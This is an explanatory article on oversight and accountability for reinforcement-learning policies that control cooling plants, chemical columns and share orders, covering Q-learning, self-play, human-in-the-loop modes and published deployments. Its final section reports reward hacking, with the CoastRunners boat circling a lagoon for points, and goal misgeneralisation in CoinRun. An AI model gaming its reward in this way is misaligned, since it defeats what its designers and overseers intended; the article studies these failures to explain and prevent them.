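# Oversight and accountability for learned policies that act without human interaction

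## What is a learned policy, and in what sense does it act without people?

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a machine has acquired by trial and error, or by playing against itself, rather than from a programmer. Such rules come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Its best-known successes were in board games and video games. Companies have since used learned policies to control cooling plants and distillation columns and to do some trading, often with no person approving each action.

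Automatic control is much older than learned policies. A conventional controller for a cooling plant might contain a line such as "if the water leaving the chiller is warmer than 8 °C, start the second pump". An engineer wrote that line, can explain why the threshold is 8 °C, and can change it. A learned policy may start the same pump at the same moment, but engineers wrote only the training procedure, and the training produced the rule. This complicates oversight (people's ability to watch, limit and stop a system) and accountability (the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it). The extent depends on what "without people" means in a given case, because the phrase covers several different arrangements.

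### States, actions and rewards

In the cooling plant of a large data centre, the *state* is the situation at one moment, including water temperatures, flow rates, the weather outside and which chillers are running. An *action* is anything the control system can do next, such as starting a chiller or lowering a temperature setting by half a degree. After each action the system receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step and stands in for what the designers want. The reward might be the electricity saved compared with the plant's usual consumption, minus a heavy penalty if the server rooms get too warm. The *return* is the reward added up over time, and training aims to maximize this total rather than the reward of any single step. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the system can observe.

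The standard formal version of all this is the Markov decision process. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and p gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, π(a|s). The return usually discounts later rewards:

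G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the plant got there. Real plants fit this assumption imperfectly because their sensors miss things. If no sensor covers a filter, a plant with a clogging filter looks the same to the policy as one with a clear filter. Researchers call this a partially observable process. The policy then works from an observation, which is the part of the state that the sensors measure.

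### One step of learning

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy, and it shows how a score turns into behaviour. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, its current estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

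Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the cooling system starts a second chiller on a mild afternoon (the numbers are invented). It has never tried this in this state, so the old value is 0. The extra chiller burns more electricity than usual over the next few minutes, and the reward is −2. But the plant is now in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 4, because the colder water will allow savings later. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9:

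0 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.9 × 4 − 0) = 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8

So an action with a bad immediate score ends up with a positive value. If the same thing keeps happening and nothing else changes, the estimate rises to 1.2, then 1.4, and approaches 1.6. The program's policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state. No one specifies that starting the second chiller early on a mild afternoon is a good idea.

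Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that this procedure converges on the best possible values with probability 1 under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, which rules out a constant 0.5. The program must also store its values in a look-up table and try every action in every state an unlimited number of times. Meeting the last condition takes only computing time in a game, but in a cooling plant it would mean repeatedly switching off the chillers on the hottest day of the year, which is one reason engineers so often train in a simulator.

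### Why a neural network replaces the table

The other obstacle is the size of the table. A plant with twenty sensors, each rounded to ten levels, has 10²⁰ possible states, and no program will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Some games have far more. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of states at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

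A neural network avoids this problem. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters that takes the state as input and computes the values, or the action probabilities, directly. Because the same parameters are used for every state, correcting the output for one state also shifts it for similar states, and the network produces an output even for states that never came up in training. Plaat dates the breakthrough to 2013, when graphics processors had become fast enough for a simple network to learn to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

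When a network replaces the table of values, Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge correctly, as Watkins and Dayan warned. The network is also harder to inspect. With a table, an investigator can look up the row for Tuesday at 14:05 and read the values of the alternatives, but a network has only parameters that all contribute a little to every answer. Its output also doesn't indicate whether the state is a familiar one.

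### Self-play

Trial and error needs something to try against. In a two-player game the program can supply its own opponent, and this is self-play: the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the policy itself. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from DeepMind, Google's AI company. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that starts from random play:

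1. The network receives a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v.
2. A look-ahead search explores continuations from that position, 1,600 of them per move. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, that the network rates as likely, and that the search has seldom visited. The visit counts yield a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually much stronger than p.
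3. The program picks its move from π, for both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the error in predicting the winner, the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the third discourages extreme parameter values.
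5. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, and the loop repeats.

Steps 2 and 4 make the network better. Search produces better results than the network alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from the improved network.

In about three days and 4.9 million games, this produced a player that beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had used human data, by 89 to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero mastered "ladders", capture sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons,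 only late in training. This matters for oversight because people who expect a system to learn in the order humans do may wrongly assume that a strong system has mastered the basics.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to other games. AlphaZero used one algorithm with almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate training run for each. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two, though 5,000 specialised processors were generating games during that time. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

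These 2017 results depended heavily on the setting. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator because they determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won. For a cooling plant, somebody has to build the simulator, and it will be wrong in places.

### Three things "without human interaction" can mean

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own account for a general audience, described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". Here, "input" meant training data. Earlier versions began by training on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, and AlphaGo Zero skipped this step. Training a policy without human data does not determine whether anyone approves or monitors its actions once it is in use.

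The combinations vary, as two real cases and two invented ones show:

| Case | Human examples in training | Person approves each action | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee in its 2016 match | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's games during training | No | No | Not the individual games |
| Plant policy trained from scratch in a simulator; an operator confirms every change | No | Yes | Yes |
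| Plant policy that began from operators' logs; runs unattended at night | Yes | No | No |

AlphaGo Zero played roughly nineteen training games a second, too fast for anyone to follow, but nobody needed to follow them because a bad move in training harms no one. The two plants are a more useful comparison. The policy trained without human examples is under tighter control than the one that began by copying experienced operators, which runs alone. In the table, approval implies watching, since a person who approves each action must be paying some attention, but a person can watch without approving each action.

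The columns matter to accountability in different ways. If a policy started from human examples, an investigator can compare it with a human standard by asking whether an operator would have done the same. Approval and watching determine whether a particular person had a chance to prevent a particular action.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators use standard names for these arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody watches the system while it acts.

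Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, matched these modes to tasks in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They would leave the human out of tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, provided that safety constraints and fallback mechanisms are already in place. They propose a human on the loop for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and a human in the loop for restoring service after a failure, because an error during restoration could do major harm. They based these proposals on standards and earlier literature, not on an experiment.

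On their account, the most important distinction is between systems that need a person's approval to act and systems that a person can override. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If approval is required, the plant keeps its present settings until the operator approves a change, but if the operator merely supervises, the action goes ahead even when the operator has fallen asleep.

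Sharma and Pursiainen also treat the modes as ones that a single system can combine. A plant might adjust fan speeds with nobody watching, change chiller settings under supervision, and require a signature before it shuts down a cooling loop. Calling the whole plant "human on the loop" would describe only some of its actions. After an accident, the relevant mode is the one that governed the action that caused the damage.

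### Frozen policies and online learning

A *frozen policy* does not change once it is in use. In *online learning*, the policy keeps adjusting to the rewards it collects during use. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) includes among the decisions developers face at deployment whether to let the policy keep learning, freeze it, or retrain it when the environment changes.

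The two DeepMind programs differed in a similar way during training. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version had to beat the current best player by a margin of 55% before it took over generating games. AlphaZero dropped this test and, as Silver and colleagues explain, continually updated a single network. A poor update to a board-game program wastes some computation at worst, but in a working plant, such a test is where someone can catch a change for the worse before it reaches the equipment.

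A frozen policy is easier to test because the version tested is the same as the one running in the plant. An engineer can feed it last Tuesday's sensor readings and get last Tuesday's action again. If the policy is stochastic, she gets the same probabilities and also needs the record of the random draw to reproduce the action. An online learner keeps learning as it runs, so the version tested may be gone an hour later, and reconstructing an incident requires a copy of the parameters saved at that moment.

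A frozen policy, however, fits the plant less well as pumps wear, pipes foul and the company adds a server hall. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, notes that a large change in how the system behaves may call for retraining from scratch. The usual compromise is periodic retraining, which produces a series of frozen policies, each with its own opportunity for testing and its own release decision.

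Who is to blame for harm also depends on whether the policy is frozen or still learning. A frozen policy already had the harmful behaviour at release, so the first people to question are those who trained, tested and approved it, and those who used it in conditions it did not fit. With an online learner, part of the behaviour may have formed after release, from data from the customer's site. The developer can then blame the customer's data, and the customer can blame the developer's learning rule. The best place to start is probably the decision to leave learning switched on, since somebody made it.

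### What people still choose

Taylor argues that reinforcement learning is human in the loop by its nature, however alone the finished system may look. The core of the argument is short: the reward has to come from somewhere, and with current methods it comes from a person. Taylor then follows a project from start to finish and finds people choosing at every stage:

- whether the problem suits reinforcement learning at all, and whether a solution would repay its cost;
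- which readings make up the state, which actions the policy may take, and what the reward counts (one that leaves out something people care about can produce behaviour nobody wanted);
- whether to build a simulator, and how accurate to make it;
- which algorithm and network to use, and how much computing time to spend;
- when the policy is good enough to act on the real world;
- how much real-time supervision it gets, and when to retrain it or rethink the problem.

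Even AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, depended on human choices. Its designers picked the game, the encoding of the board, the size of the search and the length of the training run.

Retzlaff and colleagues take the same position and hold that it applies "even when an agent eventually performs its task autonomously". Taylor also co-wrote that article, so the two works are closer to a single view than to independent agreement. Both argue for a way of framing the field. Taylor accepts that this framing could change, since algorithms may one day find and learn real-world tasks on their own, but in 2023 he thought full autonomy in defining and deploying them unlikely in the near future.

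The argument is persuasive as a claim about origins, because there would be no policy without the people who set the reward and the action set. But it is almost useless as a description of supervision, because it applies equally to a plant where an operator confirms every change and to one that nobody has looked at for a month. If both count as human in the loop, the term doesn't distinguish them. Sharma and Pursiainen have a better term for the role that Taylor describes, *human in command*, which means that people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a person, and the system operates within them. Someone can be in command of a policy in this sense and still be out of the loop for every action it takes. People in command are responsible for decisions they made weeks or years before the harm, when they could foresee the kinds of action the policy might take but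 not the particular one.

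## Where do learned policies run equipment and place orders today?

Two of the best-documented learned policies in industry control the cooling in Google's data centres and a distillation column at a Japanese rubber company. People approved both systems' suggestions for months or longer before the systems began acting on their own under human supervision. Learned policies also set airflow in Meta's data centres, magnetic coils in fusion experiments and the timing of some share orders. Nearly all the published results come from the companies that built or bought these systems.

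### Google's data centres

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory stage. DeepMind and Google trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, pump speeds and power. One group of networks predicted the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not push the plant past its operating limits.

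In tests on a live data centre, Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, though their post describes the cut as "up to" 40% in one place and as a consistent 40% in another. They equate this with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. In a hypothetical building with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and total energy use by less than 2%.

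At this stage the operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. They learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), they also told the developers that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The request to end human approval therefore came from the operators themselves. The later system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and an operator who had to enter every change would have little time left to think about whether it was wise.

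By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision. Each five-minute cycle works like this:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The software picks the actions that minimize energy use within a set of safety constraints.
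4. The data centre's local control system checks those actions and carries them out.

Gasparik and colleagues don't use the term reinforcement learning. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, who later adapted the method for other buildings, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's. In both systems the policy is the whole procedure of predicting, filtering and choosing, so an investigator would need the constraints and the search as well as the networks to reproduce a decision.

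Google's post lists eight safeguards. In one, the software calculates a confidence level for each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. In another, the cloud software checks each action against constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system then checks it against its own. Gasparik and colleagues say the most important safeguard is that operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its on-site rules. The local check and the operators' ability to leave AI control would still work if the networks' predictions were badly wrong. The confidence levels would give weaker protection in that case, because they come from the same learned system.

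Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Even so, the improvement in energy per ton of cooling, measured against a historical baseline, rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the rise to more data. Seasonal changes could also explain it, since the system used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which impressed an operator. Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow during their trial, and suggested better learning, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. The 40% figure from 2016 and the 30% figure from 2018 use different measures, so comparing them doesn't show how ending human approval affected the savings.

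### A distillation column and a gas plant

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tested a learned policy on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that JSR then owned. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and a sudden change in the weather could upset this balance.

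Conventional automation had not solved this problem. The plant had PID control, which corrects a valve according to the size, history and rate of change of an error, and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how a plant will respond. People still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, as Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's present owner, explained in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. (Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, and Sakura was speaking at its 2026 user conference.)

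Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, learned a policy on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared the policy with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the team found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they trained it again. For six months after these checks, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

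The policy moved the valves itself only after that, for 35 days (840 hours) from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that people needed only to monitor it and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Sakura said more firmly that there was no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Rule-based limits constrained the policy, and the plant kept its alarms and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the policy and return to the conventional control system.

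The operators were less calm than those reports suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a working off switch, but by Sakura's account nobody used it. Their calls suggest that they either doubted their authority to use it on their own or couldn't tell a clever move from a fault, and the switch by itself solves neither problem.

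In March 2023, after almost a year of testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's rubber business, would formally adopt the system. The policy had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. Sakura said that by 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

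Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same control model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, which would matter after an accident. The 2023 announcement says it did, despite changes to the plant during the shutdown, and cites this as a sign of robustness. The later interview article says a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns or use "model" in different senses, and only a version log would settle the question. The team at the plant also said they were building another model and could return to the current one if the new one failed.

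Yokogawa's next large installation is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated policies that control acid gas removal, the stage that removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas with an amine solvent. Much as in Japan, the company trained the policies on a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. It introduced autonomous control in three phases, section by section.

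In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, with a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators. The announcement came out while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and it doesn't include the length of the measurement period or the baseline. Operators apparently still intervene sometimes, since the announcement reports only a decrease.

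### Buildings, airflow and plasma

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, made the most careful measurement in this group. They tested a learned policy at a university's cooling plant and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The policy saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other.

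These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but they come from a fairer comparison, because both controllers ran at the same site in the same season. Trane had also tuned its rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat. But the trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the policy did best in cool weather and at low loads, so savings could well be lower in a hot summer.

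Every five minutes, the system evaluates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that comply with 59 rules about permitted actions. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use and whether it would breach any of 24 limits on sensor readings. The system usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for disagreement among the networks. But 5% of the time, it tries a promising action with a less certain predicted outcome, to learn from the result. This amounts to about 14 experiments a day in an occupied building. The developers retrained the networks daily on the results.

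The system can guarantee that it follows the rules about actions because it controls its own settings, but it can only predict whether sensor readings will stay within their limits. In practice they did most of the time, about as often as with the rule-based controller. If the system broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permissible action, control automatically returned to the rule-based controller. Trane and DeepMind could each also switch the system off, and Trane then had to flip a switch by hand before it could resume.

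One case from the trial shows how hard a policy can be to supervise. The policy had learned to correct for a badly calibrated chiller thermometer, which read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply. It set the chiller to 47 °F, which delivered water at 45 °F, the upper limit for the supply. An operator who looked only at the setting would have seen an apparent violation and had good reason to stop the policy.

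Since 2021, Meta has also used a learned policy to control cooling in a pilot at one of its data-centre regions. The policy sets how much air fans push into the server halls. Meta's engineers trained it in a physics-based simulator, which let them include conditions that had never occurred at the site. Meta reports average savings of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water, and says it is extending the method to its other existing data centres. In its account, Meta does not say how often the policy acts, who watches it or what takes over if it fails.

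Fusion experiments need much faster decisions. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, trained a policy on a digital copy of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego and then let it control a set of the real machine's magnetic coils. Its chief executive told NS Energy that the policy had to match the machine's existing control system, which performs a few thousand operations a second. No person could approve commands at that rate. The policy kept the plasma stable in nine experimental runs, but the company would not claim before peer review that it outperformed conventional control. DeepMind had earlier used reinforcement learning on a smaller tokamak in Switzerland.

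### Power grids, railways and air traffic

Policies for large public networks are at an earlier stage. AI4REALNET, a European research project, develops reinforcement learning and other methods for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report on the EU research results service CORDIS, covers the period to September 2025. It describes work in three simulated environments, one for each field, and a tool that shows recommendations to human operators. The project's long-term plan covers full human control, a middle level at which people and AI learn from each other, and full AI control. The project reports methods, software and tests, but no live network controlled by a policy.

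The report describes these systems as critical and their decisions as complex, but it doesn't compare them with chemical plants. One likely reason for the difference is what happens when an operator stops the policy. At Yokkaichi, the old control system takes over two valves on one column. A bad action on a grid or a railway can spread across the network before anyone reverses it, and the operator may face a situation that the old procedures don't cover. The project tests for this with programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and it measures how well the system recovers.

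### Share trading

The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) launched Aiden, a trading platform that uses deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks), in October 2020, according to the release in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020). The client decides which asset to buy or sell and how much, and Aiden handles the broker's task of completing the order within a set time at prices that compare well with a benchmark, according to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*.

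If a client wants 100,000 shares by the end of the day, buying them all at once would push the price up, but buying slowly risks the price rising for other reasons before the order is complete. A policy can learn when to buy and how much, with a reward based on the prices it gets. Aiden's first algorithm used the volume-weighted average price as its benchmark, which is the average price of all trades over a period, with larger trades counting for more. RBC Capital Markets' *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution* says that clients could use it for US and Canadian shares.

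A later version, Aiden Arrival, uses the market price when the client's order arrives as its benchmark. In The TRADE's *RBC Capital Markets launches second algorithm on AI-based electronic trading platform*, an RBC executive said that it uses more than 300 data inputs, works within "guardrails" and gains experience in real time. Gaining experience could mean that the policy learns online or only that it collects data for later retraining. An outsider also can't tell from these statements what the guardrails are, who may change them, or how Aiden performs in an independent comparison. RBC has since planned to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

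Far more is public about a learned policy at the Nasdaq stock exchange, because US exchanges need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to change their rules. The policy adjusts how long an order type called the Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) must wait before it can trade. These orders trade at the midpoint between the best price buyers offer and the best price sellers will accept. The wait protects patient investors from trading just before the price moves against them, but it makes them miss some trades. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. In September 2023, the SEC approved Nasdaq's proposal to let a policy vary it.

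The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), describes how the policy works. Every 30 seconds, for each stock, it uses 142 kinds of data to choose whether to leave the wait unchanged or to lengthen or shorten it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and must stay between 0.25 and 2.5. The algorithm is derived from Q-learning and uses neural networks. Its objectives are a high fill rate (more of the orders trade) and low mark-outs (prices move less against investors after they trade).

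A fixed rule overrides the policy when a share's price becomes unusually unstable. The system compares the price range over the last three seconds with a threshold from the previous day's trading. If the range exceeds the threshold, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds, a more cautious setting than any the policy can choose, and stays there for at least 750 milliseconds. The system also uses this wait if the policy's signal fails to arrive.

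Nasdaq retrains the policy weekly, outside trading hours, and uses the new version only if it does better on the two objectives. The policy does not change between retrainings. The exchange must ask the SEC before it changes the data inputs, the limits or the size of the steps, but it need not ask when retraining changes the weight of each input. It promised to keep every version for the SEC to examine and to warn traders if it expects a new one to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more. The filing is unclear about who decides that a new version is better. In one passage the exchange does, and in another "the System" does.

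One critic, R.T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote four letters to the SEC, argued that the same order in the same market conditions could get a different wait in August than in May, and that this amounted to discretion, which brokers may exercise but exchanges may not. The SEC replied that Nasdaq fixes the procedures before each trading day and that the policy can't depart from them. It conceded that the full details of the model were "not readily intelligible" and that predicting a particular wait would be immensely difficult, even for Nasdaq. It was satisfied because everyone could understand the objectives, the inputs and the limits. The stakes were also modest, since M-ELO trades made up about 0.12% of the value of US share trading in July 2023.

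Nasdaq's evidence for the change came from simulations with data from early 2022, which showed a 20.3% increase in fill rates and an 11.4% reduction in mark-outs. Nasdaq added these together and presented them as a combined improvement of 31.7%, but the sum has no clear meaning because the two percentages measure different things. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that after the rollout ended in the second quarter of 2024, Nasdaq's chief executive claimed 20% more volume and 20% better fill rates in actual use. The live gain in fill rates is close to the simulated one, but it is also Nasdaq's own figure.

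### What the companies leave out

Filings like Nasdaq's are unusual in finance. Brokers can use an algorithm without that kind of approval, and firms that trade with their own money have little reason to tell competitors what works. Nobody outside these firms can say how many learned policies are trading, or whether any have learned to coordinate their prices.

The industrial companies publish more, but mostly about successes. Apart from the report of 35 days without a takeover at Yokkaichi, none of the plant and building accounts includes how often a person or an automatic check overruled the policy. Those counts would be better evidence about oversight than the energy savings are, because a policy that operators stop every night could have the same average saving as one they stop once a year.

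The table sets out the arrangements at each site. "Unclear" means that the accounts cited here don't settle the point.

| System | Decision | How often | Who watches | What takes over | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (2018) | Cooling settings | Every 5 minutes | Data-centre operators | On-site rules | Gasparik and colleagues, of Google and DeepMind |
| ENEOS distillation column | Two valve positions | Unclear; operators used to act about every 15 minutes | Plant operators | Conventional control system | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
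| Aramco gas plant | Acid gas removal settings | Unclear | Plant operators, who intervene less than before | Unclear; existing safety functions remain | Yokogawa and Aramco |
| Two commercial cooling sites | 12 cooling settings | Every 5 minutes | Trane and DeepMind | Trane's rule-based controller | Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Meta data centres | Supply airflow | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Meta |
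| DIII-D tokamak | Magnetic coil commands | Thousands of times a second | Unclear | Unclear | Next Step Fusion, through NS Energy |
| RBC's Aiden | How to carry out a client's order | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | RBC |
| Nasdaq's M-ELO | Waiting time for an order | Every 30 seconds for each share | Nasdaq's market surveillance | Fixed wait of 12 milliseconds | Nasdaq; the SEC reviewed the design and simulations |

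## Why do learned policies do things their makers did not intend?

The policy at Yokkaichi worried its operators by moving valves in ways they had not thought of, but it was working well. Other surprises are failures, and most have one of four causes. The reward may omit something the designers wanted. The policy may learn a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It may perform well on average but fail in particular situations. Its actions may also change the system it controls. The best evidence comes from games and simulations, where researchers can repeat a failure as often as they like.

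### The reward leaves something out

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward because it assumed that a policy that scored well would also race well.

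The policy found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The policy scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Suppose a full race takes three minutes and passes 40 targets, while one circle of the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three. At one point per target, racing earns about 13 points a minute and circling earns 18. A policy that maximizes its return will stay in the lagoon, and further training will only make it circle more efficiently. Researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking* when a policy collects a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

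DeepMind (2020) explained the circling as a side effect of *reward shaping*, which means giving small rewards on the way to a goal because a policy learns slowly from a single reward at the end. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best if the small rewards are *potential-based*. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance the boat has covered towards the finish, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

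γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With the discount factor γ at 1, a boat loses as much reward by going back as it gained by going forward, so a full circle gives no net reward. In CoastRunners, however, the targets gave reward on every lap.

If the reward for a policy that runs a cooling plant counts electricity and server temperature but not wear, the policy might start and stop a chiller forty times a day. Developers often patch rewards by adding penalties, and the company could add one for each start. But Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, point out that it is hard to anticipate which action on the way to an accident will be the crucial one. A badly chosen penalty can also backfire. In their example, a policy that should cross a maze quickly avoids the task altogether, to keep down the time it takes.

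There is also a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. A stand-in reward is *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises its return can lower the return on what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, across all stochastic policies, a stand-in can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives everything the same score. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the choice of policies is narrower, for example among deterministic policies alone. Designers therefore can't assume there is no gap, although the proof doesn't show how often training will find one.

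Anyone who watched a single race would have seen the CoastRunners failure. A test that checked only the score would have missed it, however many races it covered, and would have rated the policy above human players. To catch the failure, the test had to include a measure that the reward left out, such as finishing time. OpenAI could also have foreseen this type of failure, since its researchers had already discussed it in an earlier paper. Someone who studied the map and knew that the targets reappeared could even have found this particular instance in advance. A similar flaw would be much harder to spot in a plant with thousands of sensors.

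### The goal fits only the training levels

In the next experiment the reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, and the policy learned to get there past enemies and obstacles. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the policy still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

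In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. This can be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a skilled policy can get far in pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that can no longer jump, for example, gets stuck near the start.

"Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not separate the two goals. The policy tends to pick up whichever is easier to learn, and going right is probably easier than recognizing a coin. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was wrong under the training reward, because the designers never had to decide whether they meant the colour or the shape.

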